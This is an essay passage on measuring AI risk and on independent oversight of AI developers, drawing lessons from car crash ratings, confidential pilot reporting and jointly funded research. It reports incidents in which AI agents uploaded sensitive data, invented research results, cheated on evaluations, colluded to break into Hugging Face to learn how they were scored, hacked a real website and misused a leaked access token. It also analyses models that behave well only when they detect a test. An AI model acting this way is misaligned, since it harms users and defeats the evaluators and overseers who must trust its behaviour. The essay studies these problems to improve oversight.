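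This objection is sound for some of the indicators. One measures how well a company prevents customers from removing a model's safeguards by further training, which a company that gives away the weights can hardly do. But Mistral could release its weights and still publish a safety framework, as the reviewers recommended, or a policy to protect whistle-blowers. Z.ai also releases its models' weights, and it scored more than twice as high as Mistral, though still badly.

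Axios points out that the institute has long called for strong action on AI, and that several reviewers share its fears. Sceptical reviewers might have given higher grades to companies that doubt the danger. The choice of reviewers matters less for checking whether a company has published a document than for grading existential safety, which depends on how large the reviewers think the threat is. No company got more than a D+ in that category.

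### Bad news that developers published themselves

Developers have also released findings that make their products look worse. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol goes beyond what users intend more often than the previous model did. The company had the new model redo real coding tasks that employees had given to earlier models. In about 1 in 400 tasks, it did something that "a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to", such as uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service or inventing research results. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* credits OpenAI for publishing this.

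OpenAI does not resist every unwelcome measurement, since it ran this test when nobody outside the company had the data to do so. This reassured METR, because if OpenAI detects and reports open cheating, it would probably also notice something worse. But METR also warned that a future model with fewer visible faults might only have learned to hide them. Transformer adds that another tester, Apollo Research, found the new model much less likely than the last to mention that it was being tested. The model may not have known, or it may have known and not said so.

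Publication also did OpenAI fairly little harm. OpenAI described the absolute rate as low and advised people to supervise the model on long tasks, and that advice moves some of the responsibility to its customers.

A harder test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking abilities. OpenAI let the research groups METR and Redwood investigate, and both published reports in August alongside its own. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seemed to be aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation was scored.

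These reports put responsibility on the company that had granted the access, and they gave the public details found only in OpenAI's records. However, OpenAI could not have kept the attack secret, because Hugging Face had disclosed it before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably to blame. OpenAI was going to face questions anyway, so an open investigation may have been its best remaining choice.

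OpenAI (2026) disclosed two further incidents on 4 August. In one, the testing company Irregular had told models that they had no internet access but had connected them by mistake. It had also invented a company for them to attack, but the name happened to match a real website, and a model broke into that site. OpenAI published a prompt and detailed account, in which it acknowledged that it needs to review its approach to outside testing. It emphasised the testers' configuration and the reduced safeguards more than the models' behaviour. That explanation is accurate as far as anyone knows, but it is also the one that leaves OpenAI least responsible.

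In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could see how a company reached a decision and what its staff believed at the time. In the older cases, that information usually came out only in court or at an inquiry. The value of this access will depend largely on whether evaluators can publish what they find without the company's approval.

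### Governments as users of the numbers

The American government that tried to exclude Imran Ahmed took a different view of tests of frontier models. The *AI Safety Index* reports that in June 2026, within days of Anthropic releasing its model Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it on national security grounds. An earlier Anthropic system had found thousands of unknown security flaws in widely used software. Later that month, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the government asked OpenAI to release its new models first to a small group of partners.

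Officials risked little blame for either model, and evidence that the models were dangerous strengthened their case for controlling them. But the Center's findings supported regulation that the administration considered censorship. The different responses fit Rayner's idea that institutions keep out information that contradicts their plans, though a government may also have ordinary reasons to treat hacking and speech differently.

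Britain's AISI had to report on its own conduct. In late July its staff noticed unusual transfers of data from a hacking test and stopped the test within about an hour. They identified 19 events in which models had gone beyond the exercise, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another developer's models. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another model had left in public. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access without telling them how they could use it, and it named this as a possible cause instead of blaming the developers alone. AISI exists to find such behaviour, so admitting a mistake in one test probably threatened it less than a similar admission would threaten a company with a product to sell.

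## What the older cases suggest for measuring AI risk

AISI had no product to protect when it reported its own mistakes. Carmakers, airlines and regulators usually have more to lose from an unwelcome measurement, yet a few arrangements have kept such measurements going for decades. These arrangements depended on details such as who paid, who held the evidence and who could publish it, some of which would be much easier to copy for AI than others.

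### Crash ratings for cars

On 4 February 1997 the European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) published crash-test ratings for seven small cars, scoring each out of four stars for how well it protected the people inside. The best, the Ford Fiesta, got three stars, and the Rover 100 got one. According to What Car?'s *The history of Euro NCAP crash tests*, the result put off so many buyers that Rover soon stopped selling the car.

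Carmakers attacked Euro NCAP's crash tests, claiming that no car could earn four stars and that they would have to build cars like battering rams to pass (The AA, *20 years of Euro NCAP*, 2017). Five months later, Volvo's S40 became the only one of 13 family cars to earn four stars (Euro NCAP, 1997). A new car takes years to develop, so Volvo must have designed the S40 before the first ratings came out. Its result shows that the standard was achievable, but not that the ratings had changed anyone's designs.

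The designs did change later. The European Commission's road safety department says that four-star cars appeared steadily from July 1997, and that Euro NCAP and legislation significantly influenced car design. It also cites research that found cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer in collisions between cars than those with two stars or no rating. Some of that gap may be due to other differences between the cars, such as their weight.

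The testers did not need a carmaker's permission, because they could buy the cars and crash them themselves. They also gave rival cars the same tests, so a good result was worth money. Once Volvo had four stars to advertise, the industry no longer had a common interest in discrediting the ratings.

Euro NCAP also rated how well cars protected pedestrians, but those ratings achieved much less, probably because buyers will pay more for their own safety than for a stranger's. In the first tests no car scored more than two points, according to Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests*. About ten years later, the European Commission reported that only one car had earned four stars and fewer than 7% had earned three. It expected improvement only when new legislation took effect.

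Many of the people AI puts at risk are not its customers. A company choosing an AI system has good reason to look up how often it leaks data, but less reason to pay extra for a system that is harder for someone else to use to make a biological weapon. Public ratings may therefore make AI products more reliable without doing much to reduce the worst dangers.

### Confidential reports from pilots

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing 92 people, after its crew misunderstood a controller's clearance. Six weeks earlier another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts.

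The FAA started a reporting scheme the following April, but most aviation organisations opposed it. They believed the agency had manipulated or left out data they had given it for an earlier study of near-collisions (Eisenbraun, 1980, *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*). The FAA could also punish people for the mistakes it was asking them to report. It therefore agreed to fund a new scheme run by NASA, which does not regulate airlines. The NASA scheme opened in April 1976.

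A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a form with a detachable strip that identifies them. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the name attached. For other reports, an analyst may phone for details before NASA returns the strip as a receipt and deletes any information that could identify the people involved.

FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) promises that the agency will not ask NASA for these reports. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it can still record it, but it will not fine the person or suspend their licence if they meet four conditions:

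- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime, accident or lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found them in violation in the previous five years.
- They reported it to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it.

The original terms were more generous, because one report protected everyone involved in the incident. In 1979 the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish the protection from penalties. He told Congress it had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots over two years, while the agency had completed 324. He also said one airline was giving its pilots blank forms so they could protect themselves. The chairman of the House subcommittee replied that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA did not check with NASA within the 45 days allowed.

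Some of Bond's critics suspected another motive, because a NASA study of the reports had just contradicted the FAA's projections of near-collisions. Whatever his motive, his objection was partly sound, because blocking a quarter of enforcement actions is a real drawback. The eventual compromise protected only the person who reports.

The best evidence that the design worked is that people used it. In testimony Eisenbraun cites, the scheme's supporters said reports rose about tenfold when NASA took over. An earlier FAA scheme for reporting near-collisions had collapsed after the agency withdrew its promise of immunity. The FAA seems to have offered a waiver in its own 1975 scheme too, so pilots' trust in NASA may have mattered more than the promise of immunity. But pilots' organisations also began to recommend the system when NASA took over, which may have contributed to the rise.

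By April 2026 NASA had received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts. In one early case, two reports showed that controllers near Las Vegas were sending pilots to 3,500 feet over ground where the lowest safe altitude could be 4,800 feet. The FAA then changed its procedures. NASA accepts that nobody can know how many accidents the reporting system has prevented.

Collecting reports does not ensure that anyone acts on them. In January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. FlightGlobal reported that the NTSB then found 15,214 close encounters between helicopters and commercial aircraft there between October 2021 and December 2024, about 13 a day. The data came from a voluntary reporting system that the FAA could have consulted at any time. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over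 Potomac River in Washington* (2026) concludes that the FAA did not analyse such data sufficiently or act on it in time. According to the Washington Examiner, NTSB staff said that FAA managers "often discouraged filing reports because it made the facility look bad".

AI developers have the same problem that airlines had in 1974. When an AI agent breaks out of a test at one company, staff at other companies need to know how. A body that neither regulates developers nor competes with them could collect reports of these escapes from engineers and outside testers.

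However, anonymity would be harder to provide. Aviation organisations backed NASA's system only after the FAA agreed to remove the names of airlines and the makes and models of aircraft from the database. Only a few companies build frontier models, so a detailed report of an unusual incident might identify the developer even without its name. Removing the model's name could also remove what other users most need to know. A reporting system for AI could probably protect individual engineers better than it could protect companies.

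### Research that both sides pay for

A 1977 US law required vehicle companies to test how their emissions affected health. The companies and the EPA were on poor terms, and each produced research to defend its position. Greenbaum (2022), in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*, calls this "dueling, defensive science". When he wrote this, he was president of the Health Effects Institute, which the EPA and the companies set up in 1980 to produce research that both could trust.

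Both sides pay for the institute. The EPA's share for 2015 to 2020 was $25 million, according to its *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019). The sponsors also agree on the members of the institute's board and can suggest what it should study, but they have no other influence. The board appoints two scientific committees without the sponsors' approval. One chooses researchers by competition, and the other reviews their results. The institute publishes every result, with the reviewers' commentary.

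The institute takes no position on policy because its board worries that people would read later results as support for a position it had already taken. This policy avoids an objection open to critics of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, who could point to its campaigns when they disliked its counts.

The Health Effects Institute's reanalysis of the Six Cities study largely upheld a result that its industry sponsors had reason to dislike. Greenbaum's description of the institute's independence comes from the institute itself, but the sponsors' behaviour gives it some support. In its annual report for 2025, the institute still thanks sponsors in both government and industry, although either side could have stopped paying at many points in 45 years.

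For AI, developers and governments could similarly pay into a common fund, and an independent board could choose the testers and publish their results. Testers would then have less reason to please developers. But the institute's sponsors had opposing interests, which made it hard for either to steer the research in its favor. A government that wants its own companies to beat foreign ones may not counter its companies' influence in the same way.

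### Audits of AI developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for AI. Independent auditors would use confidential information to check developers' claims about safety and security. They would examine the whole company as well as its models, read records of how it makes decisions and interview its staff.

The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit deserves. Level 1 matches the best current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2 they would see more private information, depend less on the company's statements and assess more of its organisation. Level 4 is the only level at which they could rule out that the company had deceived them about something important.

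Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI generally and say the most advanced developers should reach level 2 soon. They consider levels 3 and 4 technically and organisationally infeasible for now. An audit at either recommended level could therefore still miss a serious deception.

They suggest standard contracts, to stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They have not settled who should pay, but they call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company. Several contributors work for organisations that test AI systems and could gain from wider auditing.

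Governments have begun to build parts of such a system. An Illinois law will require annual audits of frontier developers from 2028, which should make it harder for a company to avoid scrutiny by declining to volunteer. California legislators have proposed a registry of AI auditors. A registry would show the public who does this work, but an auditor on the list may still depend on fees from the developer it audits.

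The European Commission has stronger powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents, test a model directly or through outside experts, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are too new to judge how well they work.

The White House has chosen a voluntary approach. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on 29 September 2026 that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce it in court. A company that keeps to it will show outsiders more than it did before, but the accord is likely to be weakest when an auditor finds something the company badly wants to keep quiet.

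### Where the comparison breaks down

The shuttle's critics could use the failure record of earlier rockets, but no comparable record exists for catastrophic harm from AI. A few years without a catastrophe are little evidence about the risk, as in the example of the invented bridge. Even ten such years would be strong evidence only against a yearly chance of catastrophe above about 26%, because at any lower chance they would happen by luck more than 5% of the time. Researchers could also compare Euro NCAP's stars with injuries in real crashes, but they have no such outcomes to compare with a rating of catastrophic AI risk.

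Near misses can partly replace the missing record, which makes NASA's reporting system a more useful model for AI than the booster statistics. But near misses are hard to convert into a probability of an accident. About 15,000 recorded encounters between aircraft near Reagan National preceded one fatal collision, and nobody knows the equivalent ratio for AI agents that go beyond their instructions.

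Euro NCAP's main advantage was that it could buy the cars it tested. Outsiders can do much the same with a released AI model but, unlike with a car that has been sold, the developer can change a model on its own computers after a test. The developer may also use unreleased models for important work, and outsiders cannot buy those. The European rules apply to models that companies put on the market, so it is less clear what the Commission could do about a model used only inside a company.

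A law that gives a regulator access solves part of this problem but may recreate the one the FAA had in 1975, because engineers may not be candid with an agency that can fine their employer. Governments could avoid this by giving the regulator the power to compel tests and having a separate organisation collect confidential reports.

AI also changes much faster than cars or air pollution. Brundage and colleagues warn that the conclusions of an AI audit may become misleading within days or weeks. GAO's *Air Quality Standards*, a 1986 review by Congress's auditors, found that the Health Effects Institute had completed four of its 49 projects six years after it was founded. This speed of change in AI weakens the case for copying the institute's slow, thorough research, and for relying on a yearly audit like the one Illinois will require. Brundage and colleagues propose that findings expire when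 the facts behind them change, and that a new model or a serious incident trigger a fresh review. Yearly audits would still suit things that change more slowly, such as a company's safety culture.

Fast change also makes it harder to settle on a method in advance. Euro NCAP could use the same crash test on many cars, but an AI test soon becomes too easy or leaks into the data used to train new models. Testers can still set the rules for interpreting a result beforehand. If METR and OpenAI had publicly agreed how to score cheating before the test, for example, nobody could have suspected either of choosing among 11, 71 and 270 hours afterwards. The test questions can stay secret so developers cannot train their models on the answers.

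A model that behaves differently when it detects a test is a more basic problem. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 2% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those. Testers will see the behaviour in only 0.2% of their tests:

$$0.02\times(1-0.9)=0.002$$

If testers run 10,000 tests, they should see it about 20 times and conclude that the true rate is between roughly 0.1% and 0.3%. More tests would narrow that range around the wrong answer. Independent funding would not help, because an honest tester would get the same result as a biased one.

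In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. Researchers had exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road. An AI model might learn to behave differently during tests without anyone having intended it, so questioning its developer's staff might reveal nothing. Evidence from ordinary use is likely to be more reliable than test results, but developers hold most of it.

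### Penalties for uncertain measurements

With so much uncertainty, some people would object to attaching any penalty to these early measurements. If a test cannot tell a safe model from a dangerous one, regulators who rely on it may punish the wrong company. The threat of punishment may also stop developers from looking for problems, or from telling anyone what they find. Pilots' experience with the FAA supports this worry, as does Viscusi's study, in which some jurors punished companies for having analysed a risk.

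The objection is a good reason not to fine a company merely for a bad score, but a much weaker reason to let it hide the score, mislead an auditor or refuse to run the test. The FAA's rules similarly protect someone who reports an honest mistake but not someone who broke a rule deliberately. The waiver of penalties gives pilots a reason to report only because the FAA can otherwise punish them. If AI developers face no penalties, a regulator cannot offer to waive them in return for honest reporting.

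An uncertain warning can also justify a cheap precaution. Suppose an alarming test result is wrong nine times out of ten, and a two-week delay to investigate it costs $100 million. If the investigation would prevent the harm in the tenth case, the delay is worth its cost whenever the harm would exceed $1 billion. But a developer that must delay after every alarm has reason to prefer a test that rarely raises one, so someone else should choose the test.

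Publishing a result can itself penalize a company. No regulator banned the Rover 100, but its rating helped end its sales. An AI developer could likewise lose customers over a number that later proves wrong. Testers can reduce that risk by publishing the range of uncertainty with the result and by letting the developer correct factual errors before publication, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. But the developer should not be able to stop publication, because a company can almost always find some uncertainty in a number it dislikes.
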